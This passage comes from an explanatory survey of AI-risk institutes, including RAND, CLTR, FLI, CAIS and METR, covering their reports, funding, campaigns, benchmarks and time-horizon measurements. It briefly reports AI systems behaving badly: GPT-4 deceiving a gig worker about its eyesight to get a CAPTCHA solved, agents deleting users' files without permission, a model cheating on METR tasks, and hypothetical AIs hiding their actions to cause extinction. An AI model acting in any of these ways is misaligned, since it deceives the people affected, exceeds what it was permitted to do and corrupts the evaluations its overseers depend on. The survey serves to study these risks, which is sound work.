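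RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach from weights to the techniques that make models better, which are also worth stealing. These techniques are harder to protect than weights because an employee can give one away in a short conversation. The later report lists 44 ways such knowledge could leak.

### Six hazards in one assessment

In 2022 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) did the assessment at a RAND centre that does research for the department. They covered AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. They concluded that the overall risk had risen in recent years and would probably rise further in the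 next decade, while the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes should stay about the same.

Multi-hazard institutes exist to make this kind of comparison, and an AI-only institute could not have produced it. Comparing the six risks does not make the AI estimate any firmer, though, because AI has no equivalent of the geological record of impacts and eruptions. According to Founders Pledge, a charity that funded a group campaigning on the same law, the department based its own report to Congress on RAND's assessment. So the government used the work, but it had asked for it before RAND began, and a report to Congress is not yet a change in policy.

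### Could AI kill everyone?

In May 2025 Michael Vermeer and two RAND colleagues published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI system could kill every human through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Vermeer summarised their reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

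- **Nuclear war.** An AI that set off every warhead in the world would cause a catastrophe, but people are so numerous and so widely spread that some would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the loss of sunlight.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people, some of them in isolated places. An AI would have to find and kill the survivors by other means.
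- **Climate.** Ordinary warming would not be enough. An AI would have to arrange the production of huge quantities of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, without people stopping it.

In any of these cases, the AI system would need the goal of causing human extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to get human help or hide its actions, and a way to keep running without people to maintain it. Vermeer and colleagues thought causing extinction would be extremely hard but could not rule it out. In an interview for ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Vermeer called pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change, and favored better safety measures over ending AI research.

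The report is a useful check on vague claims about extinction because it requires a specific account of how everyone would die. RAND could do this well because its staff already understood nuclear weapons and epidemics. But the report covers only extinction, not other existential catastrophes such as permanent AI rule over living people. It also tests each route to extinction separately, which leaves out what might happen if an AI system used several at once, a danger that advocates of studying risks together warn about. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a machine far more capable than people might find a method that RAND's scientists had not thought of. The report cannot rule this out, but the objection includes no way to estimate how likely such a method is.

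### The executive order and who paid for RAND's work

RAND's most direct and most disputed influence on AI policy was on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which included reporting rules for large training runs. Politico reported that December that RAND had played a key part in drafting the order. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and the reporting rules closely matched the funder's priorities. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, and Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who co-wrote the report on model weights, had both worked in the Biden White House.

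Critics said a wealthy donor was using a respected think tank to steer the government towards speculative dangers and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also worried that heavy rules would favour large companies, an objection Jeremy Howard also made to GovAI's licensing proposals.

RAND's spokesman confirmed that Matheny and Alstott had been involved in the order, and said that RAND exists to do research on important subjects and share it with policymakers. In a recording that Politico obtained, Matheny told staff that government departments were already deeply worried about catastrophic risk from AI and had asked RAND for analyses, which then informed the order.

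These accounts are compatible. Officials can ask for advice because they are worried, while a donor's money determines which advisers are prepared to give it. The $15 million was a small share of RAND's budget, which comes mainly from government contracts, but it could pay for a large share of the work on AI. Nothing in the dispute shows that the funder dictated a finding. A month after the Politico article, RAND published the red-team study, whose null result was inconvenient for anyone seeking strict controls on language models.

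If we judge institutes by whether they changed decisions, helping to draft an order counts for more than a citation or a quotation in a speech. However, the order lasted only until January 2025.

### *Future Proof*

CLTR's best-known publication, *Future Proof*, came out in June 2021, while Britain was still dealing with COVID-19. The country's pandemic plans had assumed influenza and did not include a lockdown, and Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021) argued that the government risked preparing only for the last disaster. They chose to focus on AI and biosecurity because they thought climate change and nuclear security already received much more attention in policy circles. The choice is a good example of the breadth hypothesis because it depended on comparing hazards.

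*Future Proof* makes 19 recommendations in four groups:

- On AI, it asks the government to track progress in the technology, recruit technical experts, test the security of AI systems throughout their lives, keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons and update its definition of lethal autonomous weapons.
- On biosecurity, it proposes a single body responsible for all biological threats, a council linking scientists with security officials, and screening of all DNA orders for dangerous pathogens. It also suggests a £3 million prize for software that could identify an unknown pathogen from a patient's sample.
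- On risk management, it calls for a Chief Risk Officer, a team to run frequent scenario exercises and a study of how to protect the electrical grid.
- On research, it asks for more money for AI safety, biosecurity and forecasting, and for free computing power for socially useful AI work.

The measures with annual costs total about £53 million a year, including £35 million for computing. Ord and colleagues compared this with the pandemic's cost of more than £300 billion in 2020 alone. The comparison makes the measures look cheap but does not show that they would have prevented any of that cost.

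The proposal for a Chief Risk Officer was part of a "three lines of defence" model, versions of which are used by banks and other large firms. The departments that face a risk manage it from day to day, a central officer sets standards and challenges the departments, and an independent body audits both. Under the existing system, a risk that fell between departments could have no one responsible for it. Ord also put the model to a parliamentary inquiry in *Three lines of defence*. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, by Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, later suggested annual meetings of risk officers from around the world and, eventually, a treaty on extreme risks.

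The British government has since done several of these things at least in part.

| Recommendation | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity Leadership Council | Announced a council of that name in its 2023 biological security strategy |
| Screening of all DNA orders | Published voluntary guidance in 2024 |
| Tracking AI progress | Set up the AI Safety Institute and a central team on AI risk in 2023 |
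| Free computing for AI research | Announced a national AI research computing resource in 2023 |
| No AI in nuclear command | Promised in 2022 to keep nuclear weapons under human political control, without ruling out AI |
| Chief Risk Officer | Created a Head of Resilience in 2022, a less powerful post |

The Biosecurity Leadership Council is the clearest sign of influence, because the name is distinctive and appeared in *Future Proof* two years earlier. The others are weaker evidence, because the pandemic would have pushed any government to review its biological defences, and the release of ChatGPT did more than the 2021 report to draw ministers' attention to AI. The government had still not adopted the full risk management model by early 2024, when the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was briefing the Labour Party on it before that year's election.

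*Future Proof* also helped form a group of people who went on to work on these risks. Jess Whittlestone of CSER and Cassidy Nelson of FHI, who contributed to its sections on AI and biosecurity, later led CLTR's teams on those subjects. Jade Leung, another contributor, became chief technology officer of the government's AI institute. An adviser who takes a government job may change more decisions than a report does, but it is almost impossible to credit those changes to one organisation.

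### From a proposal to a count of incidents

In 2024 Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*, written for CLTR, argued that Britain needed a system for reporting AI accidents and near misses so that others could avoid them, as airlines and hospitals already do. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, but the government had no up-to-date overview of its own. Some regulators would collect reports in their own fields, but new kinds of harm from general-purpose models could fall outside every regulator's field.

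Shaffer Shane recommended that the government first report failures in its own use of AI, such as a system that wrongly stops someone's benefits. Under the proposal, it would also ask regulators where the worst gaps were and build a team to investigate incidents, perhaps with a pilot database. Like RAND's red-team study, the proposal borrowed a method from work on older dangers. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues had also recommended sharing information about incidents.

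*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), by researchers at RAND and GovAI, examines how a reporting system for AI incidents might work, drawing on experience in pharmaceuticals and other industries. According to the paper, no one had widely implemented AI incident reporting as of November 2025. The European Union and California had already passed laws requiring some developers to report serious incidents, but the EU's requirement had applied only since August 2025 and California's did not take effect until January 2026.

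CLTR then built part of the system itself, the Loss of Control Observatory, which looks for real cases in which AI systems ignore instructions, deceive users or evade safeguards. The government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) funds it. By March 2026 CLTR had documented nearly 700 cases, including agents that deleted emails and files without permission (OECD, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*, 2026). In July it recorded more than 300, nearly twice as many as in June (OECD, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, 2026).

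The count could rise even if agents became no less reliable, because more people used them in 2026 and gave them more to do. It also depends on users noticing a problem and describing it in public. To show that models are getting worse, CLTR would need to know how many tasks agents carried out in the same period, and mostly only the companies know that. The observatory is more useful for showing which kinds of failure happen outside a laboratory. The government's decision to fund it is a strong point in CLTR's favour, because the observatory is close to the pilot database that Shaffer Shane had proposed.

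Open Philanthropy is the main known backer of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). CLTR announced a grant from Open Philanthropy of £4 million over three years, with a promise to match up to £3 million from other donors. If CLTR raised the full £3 million, Open Philanthropy would still provide 70 per cent of the total. CLTR therefore depends on the same funder that caused the dispute at RAND, but has no income from government contracts comparable to RAND's.

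Much of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's recent AI work concerns what officials should do when people lose control of an AI system. In February 2026 it published a paper on how the British government could govern this risk. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had applied emergency planning to the same problem a few months earlier. Governments already rehearse for floods, epidemics and nuclear accidents, so researchers who know those plans can help. AI specialists still have to explain what an emergency team could do to a system that is copying itself between data centres.

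## Future of Life Institute (many risks) and Center for AI Safety (AI only)

RAND and CLTR mostly advise officials directly. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also lobby, but they put much of their effort into persuading the public, with open letters, company scorecards and difficult tests for AI models. The physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others founded FLI in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology in general. The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks co-founded CAIS in 2022 to reduce risks from AI alone. Each issued a well-known warning about AI in the spring of 2023, and both backed the same California bill a year later.

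### The 2015 grants

FLI's stated scope covered several hazards, but its first large project was about AI. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico on keeping AI beneficial, and a $10 million gift from Elon Musk then paid for research. Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that experts had reviewed almost 300 proposals and chosen 37 teams to share about $7 million over three years. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the roughly $6 million that FLI had planned to give.

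The average grant was about $190,000, roughly enough for one junior researcher, though Oxford's FHI got about a quarter of the total. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), one team wanted to teach AI systems to infer people's preferences from their body language, and another wanted to build a system that could explain its decisions. FLI money also helped pay for MIRI's work on logical induction. The programme mattered because it let university researchers compete for safety grants when almost nobody else offered them. Musk had given the money for AI, so the programme had little to do with FLI's interest in other hazards.

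### A letter and a sentence

In late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), FLI wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause and governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. The request did not cover other AI research or products already on the market, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

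The Center for AI Safety followed on 30 May with its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement holds that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger to pandemics and nuclear war, but it does not ask anyone to stop anything. It uses these other hazards to show how serious AI is, whereas the Future of Life Institute wrote only about AI despite studying many risks.

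The difference in wording affected who signed. FLI's letter had more than 1,100 signatories at its launch, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Fortune (2023), and eventually more than 30,000. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. All three signed CAIS's statement, which had more than 350 signatories when Roose (2023) reported on it in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. Its wording let them agree that extinction was a serious risk without slowing their companies down. CAIS also confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, whereas pranksters had added false names to FLI's letter, including Xi Jinping's.

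Both warnings made headlines around the world, but no major developer paused. Musk registered his own AI company, xAI, in the same month he signed FLI's letter. Politicians were more responsive. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament, several of them leading its work on the AI Act, wrote that they shared some of FLI's concerns and called for a world summit on AI and rules on general-purpose models. The final Act contains such rules, but the letter cannot fully explain them, because Parliament was already working on the subject and had heard testimony from Tegmark a year earlier.

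The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, both quoted CAIS's sentence in speeches that autumn. Sunak had announced the Bletchley Park summit eight days after CAIS published the sentence. This timing is only weak evidence that the sentence led to the summit, because the release of ChatGPT, FLI's letter and private advice also gave him reasons to act. FLI's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) also presents the summit as a response to FLI's call for urgency. The quotations show that CAIS gave leaders a convenient way to explain their concern, but not that they would otherwise have ignored the risk.

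### Present harms and missing evidence

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, whose earlier paper on language models FLI's letter had cited, were among the letter's sharpest critics. They argued that FLI was frightening people with imaginary future minds while companies exploited workers, took other people's data and concentrated power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose how they build their systems. Other critics thought CAIS's statement flattered the executives who signed it by implying that their products might be powerful enough to end the world.

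Hendrycks said in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments should confront immediate and extreme risks together, and pointed out that the public had ignored pandemics until COVID-19. The Future of Life Institute has also campaigned against deepfakes and autonomous weapons, which are already harming people.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, those who read about catastrophic risks worried more about them but did not worry less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This answers the objection as far as public opinion is concerned, but Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether legislators have less time,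 or donors less money, for present harms.

Critics also complained that CAIS gave no argument for its claim. Hendrycks and two colleagues set out their reasons in a separate paper the month after the statement. The survey by Grace and colleagues is a better guide to opinion in the field because it also counted researchers who were not worried, whereas a list of signatures leaves out everyone who disagrees. The statement did achieve CAIS's more modest stated aim, which was to let experts who were privately concerned see how many others shared their concern.

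### From a pause to a prohibition

On 22 October 2025, FLI issued a statement asking for a ban on developing superintelligence, a month after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book calling for a halt. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. More than 700 people had signed the statement at its launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety later counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

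The new statement drew broader political support than the 2023 letter but was less precise. Under the letter, developers could at least compare a planned system with GPT-4. They have no agreed test for superintelligence, and FLI did not say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. All of them would do so only if their main competitors, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify. FLI complains that these proposals do not define what would start or end a pause, or who would judge, but its own statement has much the same weakness.

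### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) most systematic work on AI companies is its *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. FLI's staff gathered public documents, test results and replies to a company survey, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside reviewers then graded each company in the areas they knew best. They applied absolute standards and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

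| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | F |

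The letter grades exaggerate some differences because FLI rounds down. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, so its apparent fall may reflect a very small change, and xAI missed a passing grade by 0.05. The last column is more informative because it covers companies' plans and research for controlling systems at least as capable as people, and no company scored above a D+. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, which became the headline of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

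The index has to rely on what companies choose to reveal. For example, it cannot grade how well they protect their model weights, because they rarely publish the details. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered FLI's survey and whether it endorsed FLI's 2025 statement, so a company could lose marks for disagreeing with FLI.

The reviewers are independent of FLI but not of the wider AI safety research community. They include Stuart Russell of CHAI, Robert Trager of GovAI and David Krueger, who initiated CAIS's 2023 statement. Tallinn, who sits on FLI's board, was an early investor in Anthropic, which ranked first. He did not grade any of the companies. FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

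Five of the nine companies answered the survey, which suggests that some of them care about their grade. It is harder to show that the index has made any of them safer. Meta rose in the index partly because it published a more detailed safety framework, but new laws in Europe and the United States gave it reason to do that regardless of the index.

### How far FLI has narrowed

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) once did a good deal of work on nuclear weapons. According to its *Our history*, it gathered the support of 3,700 scientists in 100 countries for the 2017 UN treaty banning them. In 2022 it gave an award to the scientists who discovered nuclear winter, and it offered at least $3 million for research on the effects of nuclear war (Future of Life Institute, 2022). It has done less on biology, though in 2019 it honoured Matthew Meselson, who helped bring about the ban on biological weapons.

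Since then FLI has narrowed its work almost entirely to AI. FLI's *About us* still names biotechnology and nuclear technology, but its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* emphasizes "advanced AI". FLI now advertises itself as the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, although MIRI is 14 years older. In July 2026 FLI's *Our people* listed 38 staff, 20 of them in policy, and none had a job title that mentioned nuclear weapons or biology. FLI's 2024 annual report is nearly all about AI, apart from a joint letter with a group of former world leaders about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

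FLI is still interested in other hazards, but mostly in how AI affects them. In 2023 it made a short film about AI in nuclear command, and a year later it gave the Federation of American Scientists $1.5 million to study how AI affects nuclear weapons, biology and cybersecurity. Funding such work is a practical way to study interacting risks, because FLI pays people who already know the other hazards.

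FLI's leaders chose to narrow its work to AI, and donors did not force them to. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI about $665 million, by press accounts, with no conditions. This left FLI much freer than FHI or GCRI to study whatever its leaders thought most important. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* shows that it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants, $5.8 million on media and outreach and $5.0 million on staff. It accepts no money from AI companies or governments.

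### The Center for AI Safety's research

CAIS does its own technical research as well as campaigning. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to ideas such as honesty. They gave models pairs of prompts, one asking for honesty and the other for lies, and compared the resulting internal numbers.

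To use invented numbers, if honest prompts put a model at (5, 2) and dishonest ones put it at (1, 2), only the first number tracks honesty. A new answer at (2, 7) would then look dishonest. Researchers can also raise the first number while the model is writing to make it more truthful. Zou and colleagues did this to improve models' scores on TruthfulQA, FHI's test of popular misconceptions. The method could still mislead people if the pattern reflects something else that happened to accompany honesty in the examples.

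CAIS researchers later used the same idea to build "circuit breakers", which disrupt a model's internal state when it starts to produce something dangerous. In a competition with cash prizes, people needed 20,000 attempts to defeat one model with this protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024).

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need but leave out the most dangerous details. Developers can run the test far more cheaply than RAND's seven-week exercise, but a high score doesn't show that a model would help someone carry out an attack. Specialists in biology and security helped write the questions, so CAIS, like GovAI, got its knowledge of other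 hazards from outside the institute.

Li and colleagues also tried to make models forget such knowledge. One model's score on the biology questions fell from 64 to 31 per cent, where random guessing would score 25, and its general knowledge hardly declined. But Łucki and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most of the lost ability by training such a model on just ten unrelated examples, which showed that the method had hidden much of the knowledge without removing it.

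CAIS's two best-known tests measure capability. One of them, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 very hard questions that CAIS and the company Scale AI collected from experts in many subjects. The best models scored under 10 per cent when the exam came out in early 2025, partly because the organisers had rejected questions that existing models could answer. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5 per cent.

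The Remote Labor Index, also made with Scale AI, tests AI agents on freelance jobs that clients had paid people to do, such as animation, architectural drawing and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would find the result at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

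These tests help officials see how fast AI is improving, but they can also give developers a target, and a better score does not make a model safer. CAIS researchers made a similar criticism of other people's work in a 2024 paper on "safetywashing", finding that scores on many supposed safety tests rise simply because models become more capable. HarmBench, CAIS's test of how well models refuse harmful requests, has been used more directly for safety. CAIS reports that the American and British AI safety institutes relied on it when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

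CAIS also lends computing power to other researchers, much as FLI gives them money. By the end of 2024, about 350 people had used its cluster and produced 109 papers. In 2022, its first year, CAIS had five employees, took in $6.7 million and spent $0.8 million, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*. Its computing cluster, benchmarks and Washington office suggest that it has since grown much larger.

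### SB 1047 and what survived

CAIS came closest to changing the law in California, where its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. FLI made supporting the bill the centre of its American work that year. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

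OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic said that once amended, its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Opponents questioned Hendrycks's motives because he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and might have gained business from the bill. He gave up his shares. He has also advised xAI since 2023, for a salary of $1 and no shares, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025).

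The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law based on a model's size and cost could give people false confidence, because smaller models might be just as dangerous in some uses. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed Wiener's replacement bill, SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
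|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Yes | No |

The new rules kept the disclosure requirements for companies but dropped the provisions that would have let outsiders check or stop the companies. Companies can face fines of up to $1 million for breaking the rules.

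CAIS deserves some of the credit for SB 53, since so much of it came from the earlier bill that CAIS had sponsored. But Wiener wrote both bills, and other groups sponsored SB 53, including Encode, a youth organisation that had also worked on the earlier bill. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 brings back outside audits, which it will require of large frontier developers from 2028. CAIS's other clear result from 2024 was smaller but more direct. It organised a bipartisan letter from members of Congress, which it says helped secure $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute.

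## METR (AI only)

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that measures what the most advanced AI agents can do and studies whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is the most specialised of the twelve organisations, since it does not work on most other AI risks. With AI companies' consent, it already does something similar to the yearly outside audits that California left out of SB 53.

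### From theory to testing

METR began inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021 to work on alignment theory. ARC's best-known problem is eliciting latent knowledge, meaning how to make a model report what it knows. ARC's example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault that people watch on a camera feed. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the system may know the diamond is gone while the people watching do not. Training the system to answer questions may not help, because people would grade its answers by looking at the screen, so an honest system would get the same grades as one that told people what the screen led them to believe.

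Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI, led a separate team at ARC that tested real models. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team checked whether it could copy itself to new computers and acquire money on its own. It could not, although in one test it got a gig worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. The team left ARC in December 2023 and took the name METR. Two years earlier, GovAI had left an institute that studied many risks, but ARC studied only AI, so a team can leave its host for reasons unrelated to the range of risks the host studies.

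METR lists 27 technical staff and six people in operations, besides its leaders and policy staff. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and its other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from advising the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but companies give it free use of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with it on trial risk assessments. Barnes says METR has to compete with these companies for staff because it needs people who understand the latest safety research well enough to judge the companies' arguments.

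### How to measure a time horizon

Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, which is hard to relate to real work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring models by how long a task they can complete, in human working time. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time skilled people take to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

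METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates the time people need for a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts the task as two hours long. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

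The model attempts each task six times, with tools for operating a computer, and software scores the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's successes and failures. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of human time. Going from one hour to two therefore counts as the same step as going from four hours to eight. The curve has the form

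*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*bd*</sup>),

where *P* is the chance of success, *b* is the slope and *d* is the number of doublings by which the task is shorter than the horizon. If the task is longer than the horizon, *d* is negative.

For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, a four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so *bd* is −1.2 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e<sup>1.2</sup>), or 23 per cent. At the 80 per cent horizon, *P* is 0.8 and *bd* is about 1.39, so the task is about 12 minutes long, or 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour. The table shows how these figures change for a better model with twice the horizon and the same slope.

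| Time a skilled person needs | Success with a one-hour horizon | Success with a two-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 65% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 35% |
| 16 hours | 8% | 14% |

When the horizon doubles, the work people can safely hand over to a model therefore grows by much less than double. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model works, and models usually finish much faster. A model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

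### From 50 minutes to the end of the scale

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) summarises the trend in horizons as a doubling about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

Progress then sped up. In a list of the method's limitations that METR (2026) published in January, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, or doubled about every three and a half months. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95 per cent range ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and the author said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The long-run trend is more certain than any single estimate, because an error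 of a few hours matters little when horizons have grown from seconds to hours.

METR then began to run out of difficult tasks. In January 2026 it introduced a larger set, but by May it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. In June METR could not give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

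METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks where software could not simply check the answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

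This history supports the specialisation hypothesis, though it also shows that evaluating models is hard. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and it has to keep replacing the tasks it uses. Although its whole staff works on AI, METR had to skip some important releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A small team at an institute that also studies other hazards would probably have fallen further behind.

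### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Critics doubt that METR's tasks measure what people take them to measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that about 34 per cent of the tasks in one of the main collections METR drew on have public solutions, as METR acknowledges. A model trained on those solutions could succeed by recalling them. It is unclear how many of these tasks METR used in its original study.

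Fithian (2026) raises a statistical objection in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, based on a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In its January list, METR had already recommended a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks, and explained that it had preferred a method that was easy to understand.

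Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizons that METR's results seemed to imply with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent success, these horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated them from the models' scores on a different index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion rather than METR's measurements.

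METR largely accepts the underlying point. It says its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, which usually involves other people, unclear goals and knowledge of earlier decisions. It compares its timings to those of a new employee or a freelancer, who would take longer than someone who knew the project well. Horizons also vary by subject, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. The horizon is therefore a good measure of progress on well-defined technical tasks but a poor guide to when AI will replace a particular worker.

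### A trial with programmers

METR's best evidence of the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in real work is a randomised trial published in July 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who maintained large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

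The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. Developers' impressions of how much AI helps them can therefore be badly wrong. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 per cent longer, which makes a large average speed-up very unlikely for these people and tools. The programmers knew their projects unusually well, so the trial gave little evidence about beginners or people working on unfamiliar code.

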